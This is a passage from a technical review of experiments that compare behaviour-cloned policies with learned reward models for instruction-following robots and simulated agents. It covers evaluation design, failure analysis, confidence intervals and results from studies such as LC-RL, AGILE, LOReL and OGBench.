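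A policy trained with a reward model often practises in the test environment, as Singh and colleagues' robot did with a mug for about 90 minutes. A cloned policy normally runs in that environment for the first time during the test. The experimenter can forbid practice for both systems, or allow it for both by letting the cloned policy relabel and clone its own attempts, as in Ghosh and colleagues' method. Forbidding practice tests how well each system performs in an unfamiliar environment at the first attempt, while allowing it tests how well each one adapts.

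Simulators can also leak information. Milani and colleagues note that many claimed solutions to an earlier Minecraft task, obtaining a diamond, used the full game state instead of the screen image, a heavily simplified set of actions, or easier game dynamics. Their rules allow only the screen image, forbid changes to the environment, and permit simplified actions only if every method gets them.

The optimiser is another confound. If a reward-based system fails, the reward may be wrong or the search may be too weak to find behaviour that earns it. To tell these apart, the experimenter can run the same optimiser on the true reward, if the simulator provides one. If the optimiser succeeds 60% of the time with the true reward and 55% with the learned one, the learned reward reduces success only slightly. Testing optimisers of several strengths also helps, because a stronger one may find errors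 in the reward that a weaker one misses. The choice of solver matters for Fu and colleagues' results, covered in the next section. The comparison should also account for computation at test time, because a planner that simulates thousands of action sequences before each movement uses far more than a policy that outputs one action.

Pretraining can matter more than any of this. If the cloned policy starts from a large vision-language model and the reward model is a small classifier trained from scratch, the comparison mostly measures the value of the larger model. Both should start from the same pretrained network. Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model trained partly on proprietary robot data. They couldn't check which objects that data included, so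 they counted an object as unfamiliar if it wasn't in the public dataset used for fine-tuning. The extra robot data didn't help in these tests. The version that started from the released $\pi_0$ succeeded 30.4% of the time on average, compared with 48.9% for a version that started from the underlying vision-language model and learned only from the public dataset.

Finally, one system may be built for a single task and the other shared across many. To control for this fully, an experimenter can train all four kinds of system in the first section's table, which separates the effect of learning rewards from the effect of training on many tasks. A smaller experiment could compare only the two shared systems.

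### Who decides whether the task was done

A fair comparison cannot use a reward model to score a policy trained against it, because training has already selected behaviour that the model scores too highly, whereas the cloned policy was not selected this way. In the previous section's example, the reward model would rank the policy that always produces a look-alike of the goal above GCBC, although only GCBC ever succeeds.

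A second reward model is a safer check only if it makes different errors from the first. Two models that share training data or a pretrained network may both give high scores to the same behaviour that only resembles the task. The same problem arises if the experimenter uses the reward model to choose which saved version of the policy to test. Simple proxies don't avoid it either. Milani and colleagues use right mouse clicks as a rough count of the blocks a Minecraft player has placed, but warn against optimising such measures because agents can easily exploit them.

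In simulation, a program can check the cup's true coordinates. On a real robot, people can judge videos without knowing which system produced them, preferably from a camera angle that neither system used. From the robot's own camera, a cup on a tray in front of the sink may look as if it is in the sink.

The environment can also make both methods look better than they are. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, in which an imitation method with a constant reward reached about a third of the expert's score. The constant reward contained no information about the task, but it favoured staying upright, which Hopper also rewards. Curiosity-driven agents likewise do well in many Atari games without receiving the game's reward. A test of whether a system follows its specification therefore needs an environment where several tasks are possible.

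### Three failures behind one success rate

Suppose every demonstration in a kitchen moved the cup to the sink, and a user now asks the robot to put the sponge there. The robot may ignore the instruction. It may identify the sponge but be unable to pick it up. Or it may skilfully carry out a different task, such as moving the cup. The first and third failures can occur together, since a robot that ignores the instruction will often do the old task well. But a robot can also do the wrong task because it misinterpreted the instruction. More grasping demonstrations would help only if the problem is a lack of skill.

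*FIT-MAC* (2026) illustrates two of these failures in a system where a vision-language model chooses the object and a separate controller picks it up. When asked for the bowl next to the cookie box, the model chose the bowl next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped it without difficulty. In another trial, the model chose the correct bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. Both trials would count equally as failures in a success rate.

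*APT* (2026) sorts failures this way on instructions that chain several tasks. In 20 trials, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ never succeeded. It misidentified the task 12 times and failed to match the instruction to the right objects 8 times. The paper's proposed policy succeeded 13 times, and only one of its seven failures was physical. Practising movements would therefore have helped neither policy much on this test.

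Four measurements help to separate the failures, but each has a blind spot:

| Measurement | What it helps to detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the instruction removed | A scene that is enough to trigger the task by itself | The policy may use an instruction when there is one and fall back on a habit when there isn't |
| Success under a swapped instruction | A policy that does the named task instead of the usual one | A low rate may come from a lack of skill |
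| Rate of doing the old task after the swap | Skilful performance of the wrong task | The policy may have ignored the instruction or misinterpreted it |
| Contact with the right object | A policy that finds the object but can't complete the task | Contact may happen by chance, or because there is nothing else to touch |

In INT-ACT, a suite of 50 simulated tasks, Fang and colleagues measure something close to contact: they count the robot's intention as correct if its gripper comes near the right object at any moment. For the better version of $\pi_0$, this rate averaged 89.5%, compared with 66.7% for grasping the object and 48.9% for completing the task. They conclude that the policies mostly understand what to do and fail in execution. This is only partly convincing, because many scenes contain just the object to move and the place to put it, so a policy could approach the right object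 without using the instruction. When the researchers added irrelevant objects, the intention rate fell to 84.7%. It fell to 55% when choosing correctly also took common sense, as with an orange next to a carton of orange juice.

Even a correct response to a swapped instruction can be misleading. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and recorded where the gripper first closed. When they exchanged the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction, five of the six policies almost always closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. These policies might have been repeating the scene's usual task, or the instruction might have triggered a memorised location.

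Zhang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and requested a different object. Three policies still went to the location of the scene's original task, which the researchers call a *scene shortcut*. The other three mostly went to where the requested object had been in its own training task. This is called an *instruction shortcut*, because the instruction changes the destination but the object's position does not. If the object is in its usual place, a policy with this shortcut will pass a swapped-instruction test. Experimenters therefore need to move objects as well as change instructions, and to check where the objects end up. In two of the five tasks, the moved object landed in a location that appeared in another training task. When these cases were excluded, the number of trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the moved object fell from 42 to 29 out of 200.

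### Kinds of shift between training and test

Calling a test out-of-distribution says little unless the experimenter also specifies what changed. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) classifies changes as visual, semantic, behavioural or a combination of these. Different lighting, for example, is a visual change. For comparing how well systems follow specifications, it is also useful to ask whether a policy could pass the test without using the instruction:

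| Shift | Example | Could a policy pass without the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Pop the cup in the basin" | Yes, because the old behaviour is still correct |
| New combination | "Put the towel in the sink", after training on towels and sinks only in separate tasks | Only if the scene suggests this task |
| New object | "Put the ladle in the sink", with no ladle in training | Yes, if the ladle is the only loose object |
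| New layout | The sink is on the robot's other side | Yes, if this kitchen always meant the cup task |
| New dynamics | A different gripper or a slippery cup | Yes, for the same reason |
| Counterfactual instruction | "Put the sponge in the sink", where every demonstration moved the cup | Only by chance |

In the INT-ACT tests, the better version of $\pi_0$ completed 68.1% of the original tasks, 58% with reworded verbs and 39.2% when the instruction also named objects to leave alone. It completed 75.7% when both the object to move and its destination were unfamiliar, more than on the original tasks. These categories contain different tasks, so some of the variation comes from task difficulty, and the rows don't rank the shifts by difficulty. Testing each task with and without the shift would be a cleaner design.

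The shifts also affect the two methods differently. Rewording the task cannot affect a bespoke reward model, and new dynamics favour an optimiser that is allowed to train with the new gripper. An average over all six kinds of shift depends on the number of tests of each kind, so experimenters should report each kind separately.

### A worked example with 100 trials

Suppose a cloned policy runs 100 times in each of three conditions. Given "put the cup in the sink", it succeeds 90 times. With no instruction, it still puts the cup in the sink 88 times. Given "put the sponge in the sink", it moves the sponge there 20 times, the cup 60 times and neither 20 times.

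The 90 successes show that the robot can do the cup task in this kitchen, and the 88 show that the camera images are almost always enough to trigger it. The difference of two could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +11 percentage points. If the experimenter had stopped at these two results, the policy would appear to ignore instructions entirely.

By contrast, swapping the instruction reduces success on the old task from 90 to 60, which is too large a change to be chance. The words do affect the robot's actions, but perhaps only because they are unfamiliar. A nonsense sentence would be a useful control. If it also reduced success on the old task to 60, the drop would not be evidence that the policy had understood the request.

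The estimated success rate on the new task is 20%, with some uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the Wilson confidence interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from 13% to 29%. The policy therefore follows the new instruction less than a third of the time, but its exact rate is unclear. If the trials repeat a few layouts, they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is larger. INT-ACT, for example, runs each task 72 times, but these are 24 layouts with three random seeds each.

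In the 60 trials that ended with the cup in the sink, three quarters of the failures, the robot had enough skill to finish a task but did the wrong one. The 20 trials with neither outcome are harder to interpret without the contact measurement. If the gripper touched the sponge in 15 of them, the robot probably identified the right object but lacked the skill to move it. The experimenter could also remove the cup and repeat the sponge instruction, as *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does in its LIBERO-CF benchmark. If success then rose to 70, the robot mostly had the skill and the cup had been drawing it away.

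Suppose a system with a shared reward model succeeds at the sponge task in 30 of 100 trials. The ten-point lead has a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +22 points, so it is not good evidence that this system is better. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the experimenter would need about 290 trials per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a custom reward model trained on photographs of sponges in sinks led to 85 successes, that would show that training on the photographs worked, but not that the system had followed the sentence.

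### People who write the specifications

People can make mistakes in a specification before either system starts training. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), a user study in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, tested how well non-experts specify and interpret goals and reward functions. In the main study, 15 participants wrote specifications and 15 interpreted them. Of these 30, 21 had never taken an AI course. Everyone used both goals and rewards, in random order, on three simple tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car carrying a passenger.

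The people writing specifications watched a video of the desired behaviour. To specify a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end, such as the suitcase being in a certain place. To specify a reward, they filled in a grid with a score for taking each action while each fact was true. The researchers compared each goal with the correct list of facts. For each reward, they computed the behaviour that would maximise it and compared that behaviour with the video.

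Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which makes the goal impossible to achieve if the robot must also put the suitcase down. When Rani and colleagues repeated the study with five new participants and videos that highlighted which facts had become false, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In another version, 15 participants did only the suitcase task and scored facts without having to consider actions, and both rates were 67%.

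The participants who interpreted specifications chose which of three videos matched a given goal or reward. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. People still strongly preferred goals. Writing a reward took about 80% longer than writing a goal and felt more demanding, with an average workload of 12.7 out of 20 compared with 9.4.

This is weak evidence that non-experts write better rewards than goals. The lead for rewards in the main study disappeared once the videos were clearer, and the scoring favoured rewards because it counted any grid that allowed the right behaviour as correct. Four of the 21 correct rewards scored other behaviour just as highly. The tasks were small and fully predictable, and nobody trained a reward model or a cloned policy. But the study shows that a goal that looks simple can be wrong because of how the interface presents it. In a comparison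 of learning methods, several people should write the specifications for each system, and someone should check them before training.

### People who judge the results

People are also the usual judges when nobody can program a check for success. The BASALT contest has four such tasks in Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and lead two animals into it, and build a village house in the local style without damaging the village. Shah and colleagues show judges the task description and examples of good and bad attempts. Judges then watch videos of two agents and choose which did the task better. The TrueSkill rating system uses these choices to give each agent a score and estimate the score's uncertainty.

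Milani and colleagues collected 3,049 comparisons from 65 paid judges, covering 13 teams' agents, a behaviour cloning baseline, a random agent and two of the researchers. The two humans scored 2.43 and 2.17. The best agent, GoUp, scored 0.73, the cloning baseline −0.32 and the random agent −1.35. GoUp used human knowledge to break each task into steps, so its lead over cloning is not evidence for reward models. The scores are also relative to the others in the pool, so a high-ranking agent may still fail most of the time.

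More specific questions revealed two patterns that an overall ranking would hide. GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as the humans did, but judges rated its choice of location and its photographs much lower. The cloning baseline from the original contest approached existing waterfalls but rarely made one, which Shah and colleagues attribute to how rarely the demonstrators pressed the button for placing water.

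Human judgements vary between people, and judges may give too much weight to features that don't matter. Collecting more comparisons reduces random variation but not a bias that the judges share. Shah and colleagues accept such bias in a contest, where the aim is to satisfy the judges, but note that real applications would need judgements that reflect real value. This matters for reward models trained on preferences, because if the judges share a blind spot with the people who supplied the training preferences, the policy may have learned to exploit it.

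Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GROOT*, used human judges to test a Minecraft agent trained by cloning that takes a short gameplay video as its specification. Ten players made 1,500 comparisons across 30 tasks. The researchers converted these into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the probability that agent $A$ beats agent $B$ depends on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

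GROOT finished 150 points above the best competing agent, STEVE-1, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. An agent could win a comparison without completing the task, because Cai and colleagues gave judges criteria that ranked partial success. For collecting wood, approaching the trees ranked above running away. In a programmed check on nine of the tasks, GROOT matched human players on several but built a snow golem only 60% of the time.

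The two agents also received different specifications. Three people recorded six videos for each task. GROOT received the first 128 frames of the video that the researchers chose as most relevant, while STEVE-1 received the 16 frames that best expressed the task from across the six videos. The researchers say this keeps the comparison fair, and it does give each agent input that suits it. But GROOT's largest leads were in building and tool use, and the researchers attribute the building result to the procedural detail that GROOT's goals can contain. GROOT's rating therefore reflects both how much information its specification contained and how well the policy followed it.

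## Experiments that train both kinds of system on the same tasks

Few researchers have trained a cloned policy and a reward model on the same tasks and then tested both on new ones. The two most direct comparisons date from 2019 and 2021, before today's vision-language-action models, and use small networks. The reward-based system does better in both, but one result depends on a solver with a complete map of each test house, and the other depends on training data from a random policy.

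### Commands in simulated houses

Fu and colleagues created 1,413 household tasks across 76 simulated house layouts. About half are navigation tasks, such as "go to the cup", and the rest involve moving an object, such as "move the cup to the bed". A program generated all the commands from these two templates. Each house is a grid in which the agent can step forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down an object. It has 30 steps to finish. At every step it receives the command and four small images, one for each compass direction, in which every pixel carries an object label instead of a colour. This makes a cup easy to recognise, so the hard part is connecting the words to the labels and finding a route.

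The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks. They tested on 236 tasks that combine familiar objects and places in new ways in the training houses, and on 173 tasks in houses that were not in the training set.

Their reward model, LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning), is the shared reward model from the first section. It infers a reward from ten demonstrations per task. At every update, an exact solver uses dynamic programming and a full map of the house to compute the best policy for the current reward, so training works only in houses that have already been mapped. They also trained the same network directly on the true rewards as an upper bound, since those rewards wouldn't be available in practice. To test each reward model, they used the exact solver to compute the best policy for the learned reward in the test house.

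The cloned policy has better training data than LC-RL because it learns from the exact probability that the optimal policy gives each action, rather than from ten demonstrations per task. Its network is the same as the reward network except for two extra inputs, for the direction the agent faces and whether it is holding the object.

| System | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
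|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning of the optimal policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| LC-RL with exact solver | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Regression on true rewards with exact solver | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

### Why the cloned policy does so badly

In new houses, LC-RL succeeds more than four times as often as the cloned policy. Fu and colleagues conclude that language-conditioned rewards transfer to new environments better than language-conditioned policies. But the cloned policy fails about 60% of the tasks it trained on, even with perfect labels, so much of its failure in new houses can't be attributed to poor transfer.

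From the training tasks to the new houses, the success rate falls by 31.8 percentage points for the cloned policy and 30.5 for LC-RL. LC-RL keeps 54% of its training success, however, compared with 21% for the cloned policy. The proportion is the fairer measure because the cloned policy starts at only 40.3% and has fewer points to lose. Even so, LC-RL learned most of its training tasks and the cloned policy did not, which limits the comparison.

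The researchers suspect that cloning is much harder across many houses because the commands name a destination but not a route. The policy has to learn what each command implies in each layout.

The two systems also have different information in the test house. The cloned policy receives only the view from its current position and has no memory of earlier views. If the cup is out of sight, the view from a hallway may not show which door leads to it, so no policy with these inputs could choose the right door reliably. The exact solver has the map and the learned reward for every position, including those in rooms out of sight. Some of the gap between 8.5% and 36.4% comes from the map, not from learning rewards instead of actions. A cloned policy with a memory, or with the map as an input, would have been a stronger baseline.

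The gap is widest on tasks that involve moving an object. In new houses, the cloned policy completed none of these tasks, while LC-RL completed 32.1%. On navigation tasks, the cloned policy completed 17.2% and LC-RL 39.4%. A common error in the learned rewards was rewarding the agent for reaching the destination without putting the object down. A better solver cannot fix this, because it would only get the agent to the destination more reliably, still holding the object.

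### The same rewards with an ordinary optimiser

A robot in an unmapped house cannot use an exact solver, so Fu and colleagues repeated the test with DQN (deep Q-network), a reinforcement learning method that needs no map. They also tried DQN with potential-based shaping, the change to the reward described in the theory section, using the optimal value function as $\Phi$. This shaping gives the agent immediate feedback on each step along a good route. It serves only as a diagnostic here, because a robot in an unmapped house would lack the map needed to compute the value function.

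| Reward, tested in new houses | Exact solver | DQN with shaping | DQN without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |
| Regression on true rewards | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |

Without shaping, both rewards lead to almost equally poor behaviour. An agent that moves at random almost never completes a task, so it rarely receives a reward to learn from. The right-hand column is therefore weak evidence of the quality of either reward, but it is a fair estimate of how well this method would work in practice. LC-RL's 8.0% is no better than the 8.5% of the cloned policy, which also needs no practice in the new house.

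With shaping, the regressed reward recovers most of its success but LC-RL does not, so exploration cannot be the whole problem. The researchers suggest that rewards inferred from demonstrations contain small random variations. These variations hardly affect an exact solver, because the large reward at the goal outweighs them, but an agent that has not yet found the goal may follow them.

With shaped DQN, LC-RL succeeds on only 12.9% of its training tasks, slightly less than in new houses, so the new houses are not the cause of this drop. The learned reward transfers about as well as before, but DQN cannot learn a reliable policy from it in either setting.

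In new houses, a correct reward with an exact solver should complete nearly every task. Learning the reward from true labels reduces success to 65.7%, and inferring it from demonstrations instead reduces it to 36.4%. Replacing the exact solver with shaped DQN then lowers success to 14.9%, and removing the shaping lowers it to 8.0%.

This is reasonable evidence that a learned reward can still specify the task in a new house, since in more than a third of cases it was good enough for an ideal planner to complete the task. Without a map, though, it isn't evidence that learning a reward produces better behaviour. Fu and colleagues point out that maps are often available for indoor navigation, and in those cases the exact solver's results are the relevant ones. A map helps less with grasping a cup, because a solver would also need an accurate model of the contact between the gripper and the cup.

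The method used to learn the reward also affects performance. The researchers trained an adversarial discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, then used its output as the reward with the same solver, which is exact. It matched LC-RL on training tasks at 66.9% and came close on new tasks in familiar houses at 49.8%, but reached only 28.3% in new houses. They attribute the drop in new houses to the discriminator's output not corresponding to the true reward, which causes problems only when the environment changes.

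### A reward model that learns alongside the policy

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) developed AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), a method that needs no demonstrated actions. Its training data are instructions paired with pictures of finished states. For example, an instruction to put a red circle above a blue square comes with a picture in which the circle is already there. The agent can pick up and put down coloured blocks in a five-by-five grid.

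The policy and the reward model train at the same time. The policy receives an instruction $c$ and attempts it, and the program stores the states it visits together with that instruction. The reward model learns to tell the finished examples from the stored states. Its output, $D(c, s)$, is the estimated probability that state $s$ satisfies the instruction. The policy then trains on a simple reward:

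$$\hat r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(c, s_t) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like Singh and colleagues' classifiers, the reward model uses visited states as negative examples. As the policy improves, more of these states satisfy the instruction, but training would still treat them as failures. AGILE therefore ranks each batch of visited states by score and discards the highest-scoring ones before training. Discarding the top 75% worked best. When the researchers discarded fewer, the policy learned faster at first but began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

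On a task with 990 instructions about spatial relations, AGILE succeeded 99.5% of the time. A reinforcement learning agent with the true reward and an additional training objective reached 99.9%, so the learned reward was almost as useful as a programmed one. But AGILE reached only about 60% with 8,000 instruction-and-picture pairs, and its best results took more than 100,000.

Bahdanau and colleagues withheld 10% of the instructions from training, and the agent did as well on these as on the rest. But this is an easy test of generalisation for two reasons. The default networks contain one module per word and connect the modules according to the instruction's grammar, so a new combination of familiar words produces a suitable network. Some instructions are also equivalent, such as placing the agent east of a square and placing the square west of the agent, so an equivalent of a withheld instruction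 may have appeared in training. The policy also followed the withheld instructions without using the reward model during the test, so the result does not show that rewards generalise better than policies.

A change in the physics gives more direct evidence. After training, the researchers made red squares immovable, but almost every instruction could still be completed another way. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. When the researchers froze the reward model and kept training the policy against it in the changed world, success rose to 69.3%. Theory predicts this advantage for rewards when the dynamics change, but the policy recovered only about 17 of the 46 points it had lost. Either the reward model made errors in the new conditions or the policy had not finished adapting. Training the same policy on the true reward would help distinguish these explanations.

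Bahdanau and colleagues deliberately wrote no reward function for another task, whose 36 instructions asked for arrangements of blocks, such as a line or a circle, in any position and orientation. About 390 million states count as correct, and the reward model trained on 100,000 of them. People judged the final state of 200 attempts and accepted 58%. The agent succeeded 92% of the time when the grid held only the four blocks it needed, but only 24% when four other blocks were in the way. The researchers trained ten agents and tested the one that scored best on its own reward model, so a typical agent may do worse.

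These experiments compare a learned reward with the true one, and none includes a cloned policy. They show that a shared reward model can replace a programmed reward in a small world with plenty of examples. Fu and colleagues later ran their own version of AGILE in the simulated houses, where it learned only the navigation tasks and succeeded 15.1% of the time overall in new houses. They attribute the poor results to training with DQN, because their adversarial model with the exact solver did much better.

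### Learning from a robot's random movements

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) compared their system, LOReL (language-conditioned offline reward learning), with language-conditioned cloning on the same recorded data. LOReL learns entirely from these recordings, whereas both methods above require either a map or practice in an environment.

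LOReL's reward model is a classifier that takes the image from the start of the attempt, the current image and the instruction. It estimates the probability that the change between the two images completes the instruction. The starting image is necessary for an instruction like "move the black mug right", because the current image alone does not show where the mug was before.

The classifier's positive examples are the start and end images of a labelled recording. Its negative examples are either start and end images from a recording with a different instruction, or the same recording's two images swapped, so that opening a drawer does not also count as closing it. The examples from other recordings are the main way the classifier learns what different instructions mean, and removing them in simulation cut the success rate from 56% to 27%. Removing the swapped images made almost no difference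 in simulation, but it cut success from 66% to 36% on a real robot with far less data.

To choose actions, the system uses a video prediction model, trained on all the recordings without their labels. In simulation it works as follows:

1. The planner samples 200 sequences of 20 actions.
2. The video model predicts the final image for each sequence, and the classifier scores it against the instruction.
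3. The planner keeps the best 10% and samples new sequences that resemble them.
4. After three rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence.

The simulated robot arm faced a table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. A random policy generated 50,000 short episodes, and a program applied hindsight relabelling in words, labelling each episode with the changes that had occurred, such as "turn the faucet right". The researchers tested six tasks that the labels covered, including opening the drawer and turning the faucet left. The cloned policy used the same image network and pretrained language model as the classifier.

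Nair and colleagues report that LOReL succeeded 56% of the time, more than 25% better than the next best method, language-conditioned cloning. The cloned policy learned only the general direction of movement for each task and failed at tasks that needed precision, such as turning the tap left. The researchers also found that it struggled to learn different behaviour for different instructions.

Optimising a reward was not enough on its own. The comparison also included a language-conditioned Q-learning agent, which received a reward of 1 at the end of each episode for the instruction in that episode's label, and it barely learned. LOReL's classifier, video model and planner may all have contributed to its lead, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

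The same planner was also tested with a goal image instead of an instruction. When it minimised the difference in pixels, it did about as well as random actions, because it moved the arm to match the picture and left the object alone. A similarity measure based on a pretrained vision network worked better, but still about 30% worse than LOReL. This confirms that a goal image can specify more than the task requires, particularly if the robot's own arm is in it. These systems plan instead of cloning behaviour, however, so the result is not evidence about goal-image cloning.

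### Why random data put cloning at a disadvantage

The theory section's formula explains much of the cloned policy's failure. A cloned policy weights each action by how often the recorded episodes succeeded after it. In LOReL's data, the rest of each episode was random, so even an excellent first move was usually followed by failure.

Suppose moving the arm left is the correct way to begin turning the tap, and the recordings contain left and right moves equally often. Random actions turn the tap 4% of the time after a left move and 2% of the time after a right move. Cloning with unlimited data would choose left two thirds of the time. A planner compares whole sequences, so it can find a left move followed by the actions that turn the tap, and would choose left every time.

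The loss function weakens the signal further. LOReL's cloning baseline minimised the squared error of its predicted action, so it learned the average of the recorded actions. If the recordings contain two full steps left for every full step right, the average is a third of a step left. This averaging fits the coarse movements the researchers observed.

Random data suit a planner much better than they suit GCBC, because the video model benefits from a wide range of actions and the classifier depends only on what changed. Nair and colleagues chose such data because robots can collect them cheaply, and their comparison is fair for that purpose. But it is weak evidence about the usual case for GCBC, where a person demonstrates the task and most of the recorded actions are useful. Nair and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that earlier language-conditioned cloning relied on data from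 people.

### New wording and a real robot

Nair and colleagues also changed the wording of the six commands. They compared LOReL with a version that learned language only from the robot data:

| Command | LOReL | Without the pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Free rewording by nine volunteers | 46% | 21% |

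The pretrained language model evidently helped LOReL cope with new wording. But the researchers report this test only for versions of LOReL, so it doesn't compare rewards with cloning. The cloned policy used the same language model and might have held up just as well relative to its lower starting point.

For tests on a real robot arm at a desk, LOReL was trained on recordings from a separate reinforcement learning study that involved some of the same researchers. Crowd workers described what the robot had done in each recording. LOReL then completed five tasks 66% of the time on average, with ten trials per task. The criteria for success were lenient. Opening a drawer by an inch counted, as did moving a stapler any distance. The real-robot experiments compared only versions of LOReL with each other.

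LOReL's classifier receives only the initial and current images, so its output cannot show whether the robot closed a drawer slowly or moved in a circle. A policy that copies recorded actions could learn to follow instructions about speed or path if the demonstrations included examples of them.

### Taking away the errors in the reward

Researchers can rule out errors in the reward by using a goal that a program can check. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark of this kind, with 85 datasets from simulated robots and a drawing task. The goal is a complete target state, and the true reward depends only on whether the agent has reached it. Every method learns from the same recordings without further practice, and the researchers put similar effort into tuning each one.

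One set of experiments compared goal-conditioned behaviour cloning (GCBC) with five methods that learn a *value function*, which estimates how likely the agent is to reach a goal or how quickly it will do so. Three of these are particularly useful here. Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning estimates the value of the best possible behaviour using a form of dynamic programming. Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, then improves on it once. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning chooses an intermediate goal, then an action that leads towards it.

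| Task and training data | GCBC | Implicit Q-learning | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a large maze, long routes | 24% | 34% | 83% | 91% |
| Same maze, short pieces of routes only | 3% | 7% | 11% | 67% |
| Maze of the same size with random teleporters, long routes | 26% | 35% | 53% | 42% |
| Robot arm with one cube, random pick-and-place | 6% | 68% | 19% | 15% |
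| Robot arm with a 3×3 button puzzle, random presses | 2% | 95% | 3% | 12% |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball, separate skills only | 24% | 2% | 1% | 15% |

GCBC and the contrastive method in the first row both depend on the value of the recorded behaviour. GCBC uses it only to reweight past actions, while the contrastive method uses it to look for a better action, which raises success from 24% to 83% in the maze with long routes. The data came from a competent but noisy policy, so random actions are not the only reason cloning can fall behind.

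When the training data contain only short pieces of routes, the contrastive method also fails, because it estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, which is low for a goal that no single recording reached. The hierarchical method can combine the pieces and succeeds 67% of the time. This is the advantage of dynamic programming that the theory section described as stitching.

A correct reward does not make a method reliable, though. On the button puzzle, implicit Q-learning succeeded 95% of the time, while the other four value methods, with the same data and goals, succeeded between 1% and 12% of the time. On the ball-dribbling task in the last row, GCBC had the highest score of any method, although it was the outright best on only one of the 67 datasets in the main results. A comparison that used only one optimiser could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the task.

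The teleporters send the robot to a random exit, which may be a dead end. Theory suggests that cloning should do worse when outcomes are random, but GCBC's score hardly changed, though it was already too low to fall much. The hierarchical method's score fell from 91% to 42%. Park and colleagues explain that some value methods overestimate values in random environments, because they learn from lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them. An optimiser can therefore exploit errors in its own value estimates even if the reward is perfect.

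They also varied the amount of noise in the data. On the task of moving one cube, implicit Q-learning succeeded 99% of the time when the recorded expert's actions included a suitable amount of noise and 6% when they included none. Recordings without noise never show what happens after a mistake, which the value method needs to know. Clean demonstrations are normally considered good data for cloning, so this is the reverse of LOReL, where random recordings put cloning at a disadvantage. The noise experiment did not include GCBC, so it does not show whether cloning would have done better.

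Testing on a single goal can also distort the ranking. On an older maze benchmark that always uses the same start and goal, GCBC reached about 40%. On one dataset there, implicit Q-learning reached 64% and another value method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, reached 37%. When Park and colleagues tested five goals on their own data from the same maze, GCBC reached 24% and the other two switched order, with implicit Q-learning at 34% and quasimetric reinforcement learning at 75%. The datasets also differed, so the extra goals may not explain the whole change. A policy could also pass a single-goal test without using the goal.

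The benchmark is a good control for reward errors, but it covers only part of what following a specification involves. Its goals are exact states, so policies don't have to interpret instructions. The dynamics are the same in training and testing, and no task introduces an entirely new kind of object. Scripts and trained agents produced the recordings, so the results may not carry over to human demonstrations.

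### Newer experiments

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison in the simulated houses with modern networks. Such an experiment would train a cloned policy and a learned reward model on the same instructions and test both on new ones. Recent studies cover parts of this comparison.

*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to comparing the two kinds of system on language instructions. In a procedurally generated game, a language model writes new instructions for behaviour the agent has already produced, and the agent trains on them by reinforcement learning. The method beat its baselines on three sets of unfamiliar instructions, including one instruction that says the inventory requires wood and asks the agent to chop down several trees. The paper uses the game's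 own success signals only for evaluation, which is a sound check. Every baseline uses the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the optimiser cannot explain the differences, but this also means the comparison does not include a cloned policy.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses single-task versions of Park and colleagues' benchmark. Each version fixes one goal and adds the matching reward to the recordings, with five goals per environment. This is closer to a custom reward for each task than anything in the older experiments, and the recordings are the same kind that GCBC trained on. But a program supplies the reward, so the results don't measure how well a reward model would learn the task from a user's photographs or judgements.

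## Experiments in which the training data fit more than one goal

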